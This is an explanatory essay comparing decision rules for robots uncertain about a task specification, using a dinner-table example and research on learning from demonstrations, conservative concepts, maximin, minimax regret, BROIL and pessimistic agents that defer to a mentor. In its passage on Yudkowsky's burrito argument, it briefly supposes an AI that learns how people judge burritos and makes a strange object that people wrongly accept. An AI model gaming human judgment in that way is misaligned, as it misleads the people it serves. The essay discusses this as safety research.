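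Uncertainty about the world leads to a similar trade-off. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave language models a clear goal but only a partial view of their surroundings. Cautious planners relied on what they had observed, while bold ones filled the gaps with assumptions. Both solved similar shares of the problems, but the cautious planners usually had fewer failed attempts. In a navigation task, the bold planners needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they had accurate statistics about the layout, but saved little without them. Huang and colleagues recommend boldness when the stakes are low and the setting is well understood, and caution when the stakes are high and the setting is unfamiliar. In the formula, low stakes mean a small D, and a well-understood setting lets the agent be confident that p is small.

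*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares learning methods by the safety they gain per unit of reward they lose. That is a sensible way to rank methods, but a user still needs something like D and c to decide whether the safety gained is worth the reward lost.

### The table-setting experiment

Shah and colleagues measured how much variety each rule leaves in their dinner-table task. The robot had to place eight pieces, with the dinner plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. Eight pieces can be placed in 40,320 orders, and one in six of those has the three dishes in the right sequence, so 6,720 are valid. The robot didn't know the required sequence and had only the belief from 30 demonstrations described earlier, which the researchers chose because it was more uncertain than those from other numbers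 of demonstrations.

The researchers trained agents under three of the four rules, leaving out maximum coverage, and used two risk levels for the chance-constrained rule. The agents chose actions partly at random, so one agent could set the table in many different orders. For each rule, they recorded 20 runs on a robot arm and 20,000 in simulation.

| Rule | Candidates kept | Violations in 20 robot runs | Different orders in 20,000 simulated runs | Violations in simulation |
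|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-weighted | 25 | 0 | 1,962 | 3 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 4,253 | 5 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 4,882 | 13 |
| Most likely | 1 | 8 | 10,215 | 10,080 |

The robot runs show that the most likely rule is unreliable here, but they don't show whether the rules differ in variety, because all 20 runs used different orders under every rule. In the simulations, the belief-weighted agent used at most 29% of the valid orders, while the chance-constrained agents used up to 63% and 73%. A shortage of runs does not explain the 29%, since an agent that chose evenly among all 6,720 valid orders would have used about 6,380 of them in 20,000 runs.

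The violations rose from 3 to 5 to 13. The difference between 3 and 5 could easily be luck, and even 13 is fewer than one in every 1,500 runs. That is surprisingly low, because at δ = 0.3 the planner should have dropped the true candidate, which ranked fourth. Presumably the three candidates it kept together contained the true ordering rules. An agent can apparently do well without the true candidate if it satisfies several wrong ones that overlap with it.

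The agent that followed the most likely rule produced 10,215 different orders, but only 6,720 orders are valid, so at least 3,495 of its orders were wrong. Shah and colleagues explain that the most likely formula lacked an ordering that the true one contained. If the missing rule was, for example, that the small plate goes before the bowl, an agent choosing freely would get those two the wrong way round about half the time, and this agent failed in 50.4% of its runs. If about half of its different orders were also wrong, it found roughly 5,100 valid ones. That is only a couple of hundred more than the agent with δ = 0.3 found, and it committed 10,067 more violations.

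Shah and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between creativity and risk, with the amount of computation as a further consideration. The trade-off varies a lot. Moving from the belief-weighted rule to the chance-constrained rule at δ = 0.3 added 2,920 orders and ten violations, or one extra violation per 2,000 runs. If each violation counts as a loss of 10, the expected loss rises by 0.005 per dinner, and the added freedom has to be worth more than that to justify the change. If each violation counts as a loss of 10,000, the freedom has to be worth more than 5 per dinner. The experiment didn't assign a loss to violations, so it can't determine which rule the robot should use.

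It also tested only one task and one belief, and it measured flexibility by how many different orders the agent used. That number depends partly on which orders the candidates allow and partly on how the trained agent happens to spread its choices among them. An agent that could switch orders when necessary, but never had a reason to, would look inflexible by this measure.

### When unused variety is worth nothing

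A defender of the strict policy can reply that the host has no use for 6,720 ways of setting the table. The host sees the finished table, and if it is correct, the orders the robot never used were worth nothing. In that case c is zero, and the robot should obey the strict candidate at any probability, as the pass-or-fail objective implies. A fixed order might even help, since a person working next to the robot would know what it would pick up next.

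The reply is sound if the strict route takes no more time or effort than the others, if it will remain available, and if the user doesn't care which acceptable run takes place. The dinner-table experiment nearly meets these conditions. Every order requires the same eight placements, so the unused orders would not have saved any work. The experiment therefore measured the loss of variety in a task where losing variety probably matters little.

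But even there, a piece was occasionally hidden from view, and the robot placed the others first and then waited for the missing one to reappear. A robot with a single fixed order would have stopped as soon as it reached the hidden piece. If the strict route is blocked with probability q, and being stuck costs L, then c should include q × L. Suppose the route is blocked at one dinner in fifty and a ruined dinner costs 20. Then c is 0.4 even if strictness has no other cost, and with D at 10 the threshold is about 0.04. The robot can avoid most of this cost by falling back on the looser candidate when it gets stuck, but it needs a policy for doing so.

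So the number of lost runs is a poor measure of what the user has lost. The belief-weighted agent left more than 4,700 valid orders unused, possibly without making anybody worse off. With the fork, the bowl and the plate, the strict policy gives up only two runs, but one of them is the bowl on its own, which is the only way to serve the soup when all the plates are in the dishwasher.

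## Why demonstrations make the agent believe in stricter rules

So far we have assumed the robot's belief, with 0.3 on the candidate that requires the plate before the bowl and 0.7 on the one that doesn't. Suppose the robot now watches the host set the table, putting down the plate and then the bowl. Both candidates accept that run, but under a common method of learning from examples it is evidence for the stricter one, and each repetition adds more.

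### The size principle

The reasoning comes from psychology. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes a game in which people see a few numbers that fit a hidden rule and judge which other numbers up to 100 also fit. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people overwhelmingly settled on "powers of two", although "even numbers" fits those examples too. If the rule were "even numbers", four random examples would be unlikely to all be powers of two.

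Tenenbaum assumes that each example is an independent random draw from the numbers that fit the rule. If |h| numbers fit rule h, the likelihood of n examples is

P(examples | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

as long as h fits them all, and zero otherwise. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two from 2 to 64, so each example favors the narrower rule by 50/6. Four examples favor it by about 4,800 to 1. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*: if two rules both fit the data, the one that accepts less gets the higher likelihood, and its advantage multiplies with every example.

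In the table example, candidate 1 accepts one run and candidate 2 accepts three. If the host is equally likely to choose any acceptable run, plate-then-bowl has a probability of 1 under candidate 1 and 1/3 under candidate 2. One demonstration of that run therefore triples the odds of the strict candidate, which start at 3 to 7.

Shah and colleagues do not count runs. In their method, which they call Bayesian specification inference, they count the clauses in each formula and treat every combination of true and false clauses as equally likely. This amounts to assuming that each clause rules out half of all runs. For a run that both candidates accept, Shah and colleagues set the likelihood ratio at

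2^(clauses in candidate 1) / 2^(clauses in candidate 2)

Candidate 1 has three clauses and candidate 2 has two, so the ratio is 8/4 = 2.

| Plate-first demonstrations | Odds, strict to permissive | Probability of the strict candidate | The same, if the robot counts runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 12 to 7 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 24 to 7 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
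| 10 | 3,072 to 7 | 0.998 | over 0.999 |

A robot that follows the belief-weighted rule would have fetched the plate anyway, but the demonstrations change what the other rules require. Under the most likely rule, the plate becomes compulsory after two demonstrations. Under the chance-constrained rule with δ = 0.3, it becomes compulsory after one, because the permissive candidate's probability has fallen to 0.54 and no longer reaches the required 0.7 by itself.

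Counting clauses favors the stricter rule less than counting orders does here, but it can favor it much more when there are more pieces to place. Suppose the host sets out eight pieces, and the robot compares "exactly this order" with "any order". The MIT template has a separate clause for every pair of pieces, so a fixed order has 28 clauses. With clause counting, one demonstration then favors that order by 2²⁸ to 1, or about 268 million to 1, whereas counting the possible orders gives 40,320 to 1. The first number is so large because the clauses overlap. If the plate goes before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl, the plate must also go before the bowl, but the method counts all three clauses separately.

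A ratio of 40,320 would be harmless after one demonstration if the robot had divided its belief in a fixed order evenly among the 40,320 possible orders. The ratio would only cancel that division, leaving the robot no more confident than before that the host wanted a fixed order, which seems right after seeing the host set the table once. With the clause count, that single demonstration favors a fixed order by more than 6,000 to 1.

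### How a habit becomes a rule

The size principle assumes that the teacher chooses each demonstration independently and at random from everything they would accept. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) describes a different inference method but also treats demonstrations as independent draws. A host who puts the plate down first out of habit is not choosing at random, so the third demonstration adds almost no new information. The robot still doubles the odds of the stricter rule, as it did after the first.

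The robot could allow for the host's habits. If it thinks there is an even chance that the host picks one acceptable run and then repeats it, three plate-first demonstrations would raise the probability of the strict candidate to 0.58 instead of 0.77. No number of identical dinners would raise it above 0.63.

An exception carries far more information than a conforming demonstration. If the host once brings only the bowl and is satisfied with the result, that acceptable run violates candidate 1, so under Tenenbaum's formula the candidate's probability falls to zero. Shah and colleagues instead give such a run a small likelihood, ε, set so that one non-conforming demonstration cancels four conforming ones. Even if the exception only undid four doublings, the strict candidate's probability would fall from 0.77 to 0.18. But a host with a firm habit may never provide an exception.

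Shah and colleagues had six people set a dinner table while motion-capture cameras tracked the pieces, and collected 71 demonstrations. With one choice of prior (the belief the learner starts with), the most probable formula included a rule that the fork goes down before the spoon. The task had no such rule, but all but four of the demonstrations followed it. With a different prior, the true specification was among the five most probable formulas in every test.

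Varied demonstrations mislead the learner much less. If a teacher sets out eight pieces in random order, two demonstrations will agree by chance on the order of about 14 of the 28 pairs, and each agreement will look like a rule. After five demonstrations, fewer than two of these apparent rules are left on average, and after ten there are almost none. Shah and colleagues got a result consistent with this in a simulated task where agents could visit five places in any order. With ten or more demonstrations, the true specification was the most probable formula under both priors.

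In their later training study, learners that received only demonstrations ended up about as confident as learners that also asked questions, but less accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest "confirmation bias" as a possible explanation, since repeated identical demonstrations would make the model assign high probability to an over-constrained formula. "Double counting" is perhaps a better name, because the learner doesn't seek out evidence that supports its beliefs. The arithmetic above makes the explanation plausible, but the accuracy score can't confirm it, because the score penalizes missing clauses as well as extra ones.

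If we dropped the size principle and gave every candidate that accepts a run the same likelihood, the strict candidate would stay at 0.30 however often the plate came first. Shah and colleagues tried equal likelihoods on a task that required a fixed order, and this did worse because it favored simple formulas that ruled out little. A learner that sees only acceptable runs can't learn that a rule exists unless it treats coincidences as evidence.

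People seem to pay some attention to how the examples were chosen. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when the experiment made explicit that the examples came from the concept itself, but even then they didn't follow it consistently.

### What else could the teacher have done?

Perhaps the bowls are stacked under the plates in the cupboard, so the host has to take the plate out first. Plate-then-bowl then has a probability of 1 under both candidates. A robot that knows about the cupboard learns nothing from seeing that order, but one that doesn't know will give the stricter rule a probability of 0.77 after three dinners.

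Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, analyze this kind of mistake in robots that help people with disabilities. They call everything a person can demonstrate that person's *choice set*. In their example, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee upright, but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes the user could have produced any motion, it concludes the user wanted to spill the coffee, since many other motions would have spilled less. If it assumes the user could only have done something similar or clumsier, it infers the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

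Since a robot will always get the choice set somewhat wrong, Jonnavittula and Losey ask which error is safer. Their proofs assume an idealized teacher who always picks the best available demonstration. A robot that overestimates the choice set becomes too confident, at worst certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates it stays too uncertain and at worst learns nothing. They recommend underestimating, and in their simulations and a user study, the robots that did so were better at working out what people wanted.

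Waiting for the person to reveal the choice set takes too long, because people trying to teach rarely show their worst attempts. In one of Jonnavittula and Losey's calculations, a user can tilt the cup or turn it over. Even after 50 demonstrations, there is at most a 29% chance that the robot has seen the user turn it over.

Under the belief-weighted rule, though, a robot with a more cautious belief still goes to get the plate unless it also counts the trip itself as a drawback or can ask.

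### Reading rules from what the expert avoided

Much recent work addresses a narrower problem, in which the learner knows the expert's goal and has to infer which constraints the expert obeyed. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains the intuition that the constraints forbid highly rewarding behavior that the expert passed up.

*DEMONSTRATE* (2025) generates random simulated runs and keeps those with a lower cost than the expert's. It treats each of them as a violation, because an optimal expert would otherwise have chosen a lower-cost run too. But if the owner of a house walks around the carpet out of habit, this method forbids the shorter route across it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) alternates between training a policy to earn as much reward as the current constraint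 allows and looking for the constraint that best separates the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. It is also likely to forbid states that would help the agent earn reward but that the expert never visited.

The inferred constraint can be too strict even if the expert is perfect. Suppose the expert's only rule is not to hit a tree. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* shows that the learner also forbids every state from which the expert could no longer avoid the tree. This is useful for a robot that moves like the expert, since entering any of those states means a crash. But a robot with better brakes would stay farther from the tree than it needs to.

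*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes a family of methods that look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. Finding that set exactly is intractable, so researchers use approximations. Preferring a small set partly counters the bias toward stricter rules by removing redundant ones, but it may not remove the plate rule, because that rule makes a habitual host's behavior more likely.

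*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) describes good priors as essential to avoid overfitting. But the prior enters the calculation only once, while the likelihood enters with every demonstration. If the robot initially gives the strict candidate a probability of 1 in 1,000, ten plate-first dinners are enough to raise that probability above one half.

Other researchers try to get better data. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) has the learner seek informative demonstrations, because learning passively from those the expert chooses can require a great many. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) deals with physical constraints such as hinges and sliding joints, where one recorded motion may fit several kinds of joint. Practiced human demonstrators can be less informative,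 since their efficient motions may involve less of the contact that would reveal the joint. The robot therefore explores, choosing the movements that best distinguish the possibilities. That works for a hinge, but the robot can't learn what the host wanted by moving the plate around.

### When a narrow concept is what you want

Some AI safety researchers want learners to generalize narrowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for this in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment. Suppose someone tells a learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest answer is "odd numbers", which also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and includes far fewer numbers. The narrowest answer is a list of the four numbers that fit, but that isn't simple, and it excludes every new case.

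Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. If none of the other things was a poisoned burrito, the simplest concept that separates the two groups need not exclude poison. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin to the negative examples may not teach the AI to avoid ricin. A concept that stays close to the five good burritos could exclude both poisons, even if nobody had thought of either. The concept must still allow a sixth burrito that differs from the first five.

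Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues make the same argument about screwdrivers in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers should make a fairly average one, even if an extremely tiny one would be cheaper. But if its concept covers only those 10,000 examples, it may conclude that it can't make any screwdriver at all. They suggest, among other things, accepting only items that are unambiguously positive given the data. They are not sure that "conservative concepts" are a natural category with a precise definition.

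In *To me, the most natural way*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2016) proposed a more familiar method, which he thought was the natural choice. The AI would keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be a burrito. This is close to the belief-weighted rule, which chooses the run with the best chance of being acceptable.

Yudkowsky replied that the two approaches might give different results. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and make something far outside the range of normal burritos. It might also learn how people judge burritos and make a strange object that people feel certain is a burrito. He granted that a rich enough mixture of hypotheses, including "a burrito can't be too fresh", might be conservative in practice, but he thought it could be easier to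 build in conservatism directly.

I think the disagreement depends on what is on the list of candidates. The belief-weighted rule obeys "no ricin" if it is on the list, even at a probability of one in a million. If it isn't, the rule gives no protection, but staying close to the examples might.

In the comments on the Arbital page, a reader asked whether the idea was just a simple classifier that avoids false positives. Yudkowsky resisted that summary because he worried that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. A later comment nevertheless expressed the idea as a formula that counts a false positive a hundred times as much as a false negative. In the formula given earlier, that ratio sets the threshold for strictness at 1/101. But if the data contain such unnoticed ambiguities, the probability that the robot compares with the threshold could be wrong.

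Narrow learning shares the size principle's weakness of copying habits. A conservative robot that had only ever seen the plate go down first would keep putting it down first. That caution has little downside in the poison example, but it may have a larger one in the soup example. Yudkowsky also warns that a powerful optimizer may find a dangerous case inside even a narrow concept. He suggests, among other things, letting the agent propose an unusual step as long as it flags the step for the user to check. The robot could then suggest bringing the bowl alone, even though it had never seen anyone do that.

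## Arguments for and against planning for the worst candidate

A host's habits can make the robot's belief too high, and a candidate missing from the list can make it meaningless. A designer who distrusts the belief can have the robot ignore it and choose the policy whose worst result is least bad, a rule decision theorists call *maximin*. With nested candidates and pass-or-fail scores, the robot goes to get the plate under either maximin or the belief-weighted rule. The two rules can lead to different choices when scores measure degrees of success.

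### Three rules on one table

Suppose the robot can also reach a saucer. It can fetch the plate and then the bowl (the strict policy), bring the bowl alone (the bold policy), or bring the bowl on the saucer (the middle policy). The scores now measure how well the dinner goes. If the host wanted only soup, fetching the plate from the cupboard makes the soup late. If the host wanted a plate, a saucer is better than the bowl alone. The probabilities are still 0.3 for the strict candidate and 0.7 for the permissive one.

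| Policy | Strict candidate true | Permissive candidate true | Worst score | Largest regret | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: plate, then bowl | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Middle: bowl on a saucer | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 9.3 |
| Bold: bowl alone | −3 | 15 | −3 | 8 | 9.6 |

Let V(π, φ) be the score of policy π when candidate φ is true. In this notation, the regret of π under φ is:

R(π, φ) = max V(π′, φ) − V(π, φ), over all policies π′

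The three rules are then:

- maximin: choose π to maximize the minimum of V(π, φ) over the candidates;
- minimax regret: choose π to minimize the maximum of R(π, φ) over the candidates;
- expected value: choose π to maximize Σ P(φ) · V(π, φ).

If the strict candidate is true, the best available score is 5, so the middle policy has a regret of 2 and the bold policy a regret of 8. If the permissive candidate is true, the best score is 15, and the strict policy has a regret of 10. Maximin therefore selects the strict policy, minimax regret selects the middle one, and expected value selects the bold one.

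Only the last of these choices depends on how probable the robot thinks the strict candidate is. A robot that maximizes its expected score acts boldly when that probability is below 1/3, chooses the saucer when it is between 1/3 and 7/9, and fetches the plate when it is above 7/9. A robot that follows maximin fetches the plate even when the probability is one in a million.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) point out in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that a robot can sometimes hedge better by choosing at random. If the robot brings the saucer eight times in nine and the bowl alone one time in nine, its average regret is 2.67 whichever candidate is true, slightly less than the 3 it risks by always bringing the saucer.

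### Three premises for caution

The case for planning against the worst candidate usually rests on three claims:

1. Some losses are irreversible.
2. The agent's probabilities are unreliable.
3. The gain from boldness is bounded.

The first claim is true of many tasks. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the wrong reward. Correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. But a designer can include an irreversible loss in the scores. If a missing plate scored −100 instead of −3, the bold policy's expected score would fall from 9.6 to −19.5, and the robot would bring the saucer even without maximin. Maximin also doesn't distinguish irreversible losses from reversible ones. It rejects the bold policy because −3 is less than 5, and it would do so even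 if the host could fix the problem in ten seconds.

Unreliable probabilities are a better reason to plan for the worst candidate. A learner's confidence after a single demonstration can depend heavily on whether it counts clauses or orders, so nobody should rely on it much. The table's belief of 0.3 is also close to 1/3, where the best choice changes, but errors near such a threshold lose little value. If the right probability were 0.4, the bold policy would be worth 7.8 and the saucer 8.4. At 0.8 the mistake is more serious, since the bold policy would be worth only 0.6 and the strict one 5.

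A designer who doesn't trust an exact probability may still be able to give a range. Suppose the designer is confident only that the strict candidate's probability lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The lowest expected score in that range is 5 for the strict policy, 7.5 for the saucer and 6 for the bold policy, so a designer who plans for the worst probability in the range should still choose the saucer. That approach favors the strict policy only if the range extends above 7/9. Someone who has no idea of the probability still has a reason to prefer the saucer, because its expected regret can't exceed 3 at any probability, while the strict policy's can reach 10.

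As for the third claim, a bounded gain can still be large. In the table, the bold policy gains at most 10 over the strict policy and loses at most 8. By the earlier threshold c/(c + D), the strict policy is better only if the strict candidate's probability is above 10/18, or about 0.56. The gain also adds up over many dinners if the loss doesn't end them.

Even together, the three claims don't quite support maximin. Suppose boldness gains at most G, and loses at least L with probability at least q. Then strictness is certainly better if qL > (1 − q)G. This argument is useful because it requires only rough bounds, and it can be decisive when L is enormous. But one of those bounds is q, and without a lower limit on the probability of the bad case, the danger could be too unlikely to matter even if all three claims are true.

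### The robot that touches nothing

The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that maximin makes a decision depend on the worst possibility, however improbable it is. Suppose the table had a third candidate, "touch nothing", under which any action scores −10 and inaction scores 0. Inaction also scores 0 under the other two candidates, because the host gets no soup. Under maximin, the best choice would then be to do nothing, even if "touch nothing" were very unlikely to be the true goal.

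| Policy | Strict | Permissive | Touch nothing | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 5 | 5 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Bowl on a saucer | 3 | 12 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Bowl alone | −3 | 15 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Under maximin, the robot now does nothing. A robot that maximizes its expected score still brings the bowl unless the probability of "touch nothing" is about 0.49 or more. Under minimax regret, the robot still acts, but the new candidate gives all three active policies a maximum regret of 10, so the saucer is no longer the single best choice. If an unwanted action scored below −15, the robot would do nothing under minimax regret too.

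*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a robot avoids a patch of red flooring because it could be lava. There is also some experimental evidence against extreme pessimism. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) cites experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which planning for the worst return did learners more harm than good.

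A defender of maximin can reply that no sensible designer would put "touch nothing" on the list. That is probably right, but the designer would leave it out because it is so unlikely, so maximin still depends on a judgment of probability. That judgment is also coarse, since a candidate has either full influence or none.

Minimax regret also depends on which policies are available. Suppose the robot in the first table could also slide the bowl across the table at high speed, scoring −20 if the strict candidate is true and 25 if the permissive one is. The best score under the permissive candidate is now 25, and the largest regrets become 20 for the strict policy, 13 for the saucer, 10 for the bowl alone and 25 for sliding the bowl. The robot switches from the saucer to the bowl alone because of an option that it doesn't take. One might accept this because the new option shows that more was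 at stake in being slow, but the switch would still seem odd to the host.

### Worst compared with what?

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known use of worst-case planning for an uncertain goal. In its example, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that awards points for what a robot does, and tests it on lawns and dirt paths. The robot later comes across lava, which the designer forgot about.

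Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat the formula as evidence about the true goal. They assume a designer is likely to write a formula if it leads to good behavior in the training environment, judged by the true goal w:

P(formula | w) ∝ exp(κ × expected true reward in training)

A goal that penalizes lava would have produced the same behavior on lawns and paths as one that rewards it, so the robot considers both possible. It draws a sample of possible goals from its belief and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across them. Maximizing expected reward would amount to planning for the average goal and ignoring the robot's uncertainty.

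The sampling makes a goal's probability matter again, because an unlikely goal will often be missing from the sample. A goal with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing among ten samples, 63% among a hundred, and over 99.9% among a thousand. The robot therefore becomes more pessimistic when its designer gives it more samples, though most people would expect more samples to affect only its accuracy.

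An appendix to the paper identifies a further problem. Adding the same number to every policy's score under one candidate does not change which policy is best if that candidate is true, but it can change the maximin choice. In the first table, suppose we subtract the bold policy's score under each candidate from every policy's score under that candidate. The strict policy then scores 8 and −10, the saucer 6 and −3, and the bold policy 0 and 0. The bold policy now has the best worst score, so a worst-case planner brings the bowl alone. Regrets and differences in expected score stay the same.

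Any worst-case planner needs a reference point for scoring routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. The first gave the starting position a score of zero under every goal, and the robot tended to stay where it was when it was very unsure. The second compared each route with all the other routes, and the third compared it with the robot's average behavior in training. The third worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

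The planner can also take the worst case at each step separately. Suppose one goal gives −5 for the first square on a route and +5 for the second, and another goal reverses the two. The whole route scores 0 under either goal, but taking the minimum at each step gives it −10. Rigter and colleagues warn that treating linked uncertainties as independent, as this method does, can make a planner too conservative. In the lava experiments, however, the step-by-step version worked substantially better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because they sampled few goals, and the step-by-step version needs only one sampled goal that penalizes a terrain to keep the robot off it.

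On the test maps, which were 5% lava, the cautious robot entered the lava less often than a robot that took the formula literally. This was true even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The paper's main caveat is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold. The paper suggests that the robot should use its belief to ask the designer follow-up questions.

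### How minimax regret compares in tests

Regret needs no separate reference point, because it compares each score with the best score under the same candidate. This also keeps a candidate from dominating the decision just because every policy scores badly under it. Suppose the host may have eaten already. If so, the strict policy and the saucer each score −20, and the bowl alone scores −19. Under maximin, the robot brings the bowl alone because of that one point. Under minimax regret, it still brings the saucer, because the choice hardly matters if the host has eaten.

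Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compared maximin with minimax regret on 20 randomly generated planning problems, each with ten states and five actions. They drew a true reward for every problem but gave the planner only upper and lower bounds on it, which they narrowed with a series of simulated answers. The minimax-regret policies had much lower regret under the true reward than the maximin policies. Minimax regret also did better in a second test, where the planner divided computing resources between two servers.

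True regret is a fair measure because, for any given reward, it ranks policies in the same order as the value they actually earn. However, in some of the runs the planner's rule also helped to choose the questions, so better questions may explain part of the advantage. Regan and Boutilier also drew the true rewards at random from bounded ranges, so the tests didn't include the rare disasters that motivate maximin. Minimax regret also took them considerably longer to compute. Rigter and colleagues report that computing it exactly is intractable when the uncertainties are linked, and they propose approximations.

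### Averaging over the bad cases

Brown and colleagues accept that a designer may want more caution than expected value provides, but think maximin overdoes it. Their method, called BROIL, has the robot maximize a mixture:

λ × expected score + (1 − λ) × CVaR

CVaR, short for *conditional value at risk*, is the average score over the worst part of the robot's belief. The parameter α sets the size of that part, so at α = 0.9 the robot averages over the worst tenth. A second parameter, λ, sets how much the robot weighs risk. The robot ignores risk at λ = 1 and considers only the bad cases at λ = 0.

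In the first table, the strict candidate has a probability of 0.3, so at α = 0.9 the worst tenth of outcomes for the saucer and for the bowl alone falls entirely under that candidate. CVaR is therefore 5 for the strict policy of fetching the plate, 3 for the saucer and −3 for the bowl alone. Changing λ is enough to produce all three choices. The robot fetches the plate if λ is below 0.32, brings the saucer if it is between 0.32 and 0.95, and brings the bowl alone if it is higher.

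BROIL also limits the influence of far-fetched candidates. If "touch nothing" has a probability of 0.001, it lowers the strict policy's CVaR only from 5 to 4.85, so even a robot with λ = 0 goes ahead with dinner. But if that candidate scored any action at −10,000 instead of −10, the CVaR would be about −95 and the robot would do nothing. The chance-constrained rule would drop such an unlikely candidate however much harm it implied. Which rule is better depends on whether the −10,000 reflects a real danger or a mistake in the list.

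Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory whose machines wear out. A repair has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive. The risk-neutral planner never repaired anything. The most cautious planner always repaired machines in the oldest state and sometimes repaired younger ones. The moderately cautious planners avoided much of the risk by giving up a little expected value.

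In another test, a single demonstration crossed only white squares, leaving the penalty for red squares uncertain. Even at its most cautious setting, one version of the planner took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might also carry a high penalty and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. Another version, which measured each score relative to the demonstrator's, avoided red completely. So even at maximum caution, the planner's behavior depends on the reference point used for the scores.

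BROIL did better than a maximin method and a risk-neutral one in this test, a small case study without a known true reward. Brown and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee safety, because it protects only against the uncertainty the robot has represented. A successor, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extends it to continuous movements and to settings where the robot doesn't know what its actions will do.

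### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter keep the worst case but restrict the list. Their agent has a belief over *world-models*, each of which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any history of actions. The agent takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose expected future reward is highest under the least favorable of those models:

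choose π to maximize min V(π, ν), over the world-models ν in the top β

This way of selecting models resembles the chance-constrained rule with a risk level of 1 − β. But Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst of the models it keeps, while the chance-constrained agent weighs them by probability. At β = 0.95, the robot in the soup example would leave out a "touch nothing" candidate whose probability is 0.001, keep the other two and fetch the plate.

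Since such an agent is reluctant to explore, it can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person. To decide when, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor chooses the action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

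The theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's countably many world-models, that the mentor's policy is among its mentor-models, and that the rewards it actually receives stay above some small positive number. They don't assume that situations repeat or that mistakes are recoverable. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1:

- in the long run, the agent's own policy is at least as good as the mentor's;
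- the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. It adds the assumption that the agent's world-models include every model within some limit on computation, and it covers any event that a program within a related limit can detect. Let w be the initial probability of a world-model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

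(1 − β) / w

The proof works because this pessimistic model makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, so no earlier observation can refute it. While the model remains in the top β, any policy that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. The designers don't need to know what the event is, so the result also covers disasters that nobody foresaw.

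This approach makes use of the "touch nothing" problem. For every new event there is a far-fetched model in which it ruins everything, and the agent takes each such model seriously if it is probable enough. When every action looks disastrous, the agent avoids paralysis by letting someone else decide.

The bound can require extreme pessimism. To keep the risk below 1%, β has to be at least 0.99999 if w is one in a thousand, and at least 0.99999999 if w is one in a million. Some early actions by the mentor can raise the probability of both the true model and its pessimistic copy, but they can't change the ratio between them. The guarantee also ends once the event has happened, even if the mentor caused it. Nor does it distinguish good novelties from bad ones, so if the mentor has always brought a plate, bringing the bowl alone also counts as unprecedented.

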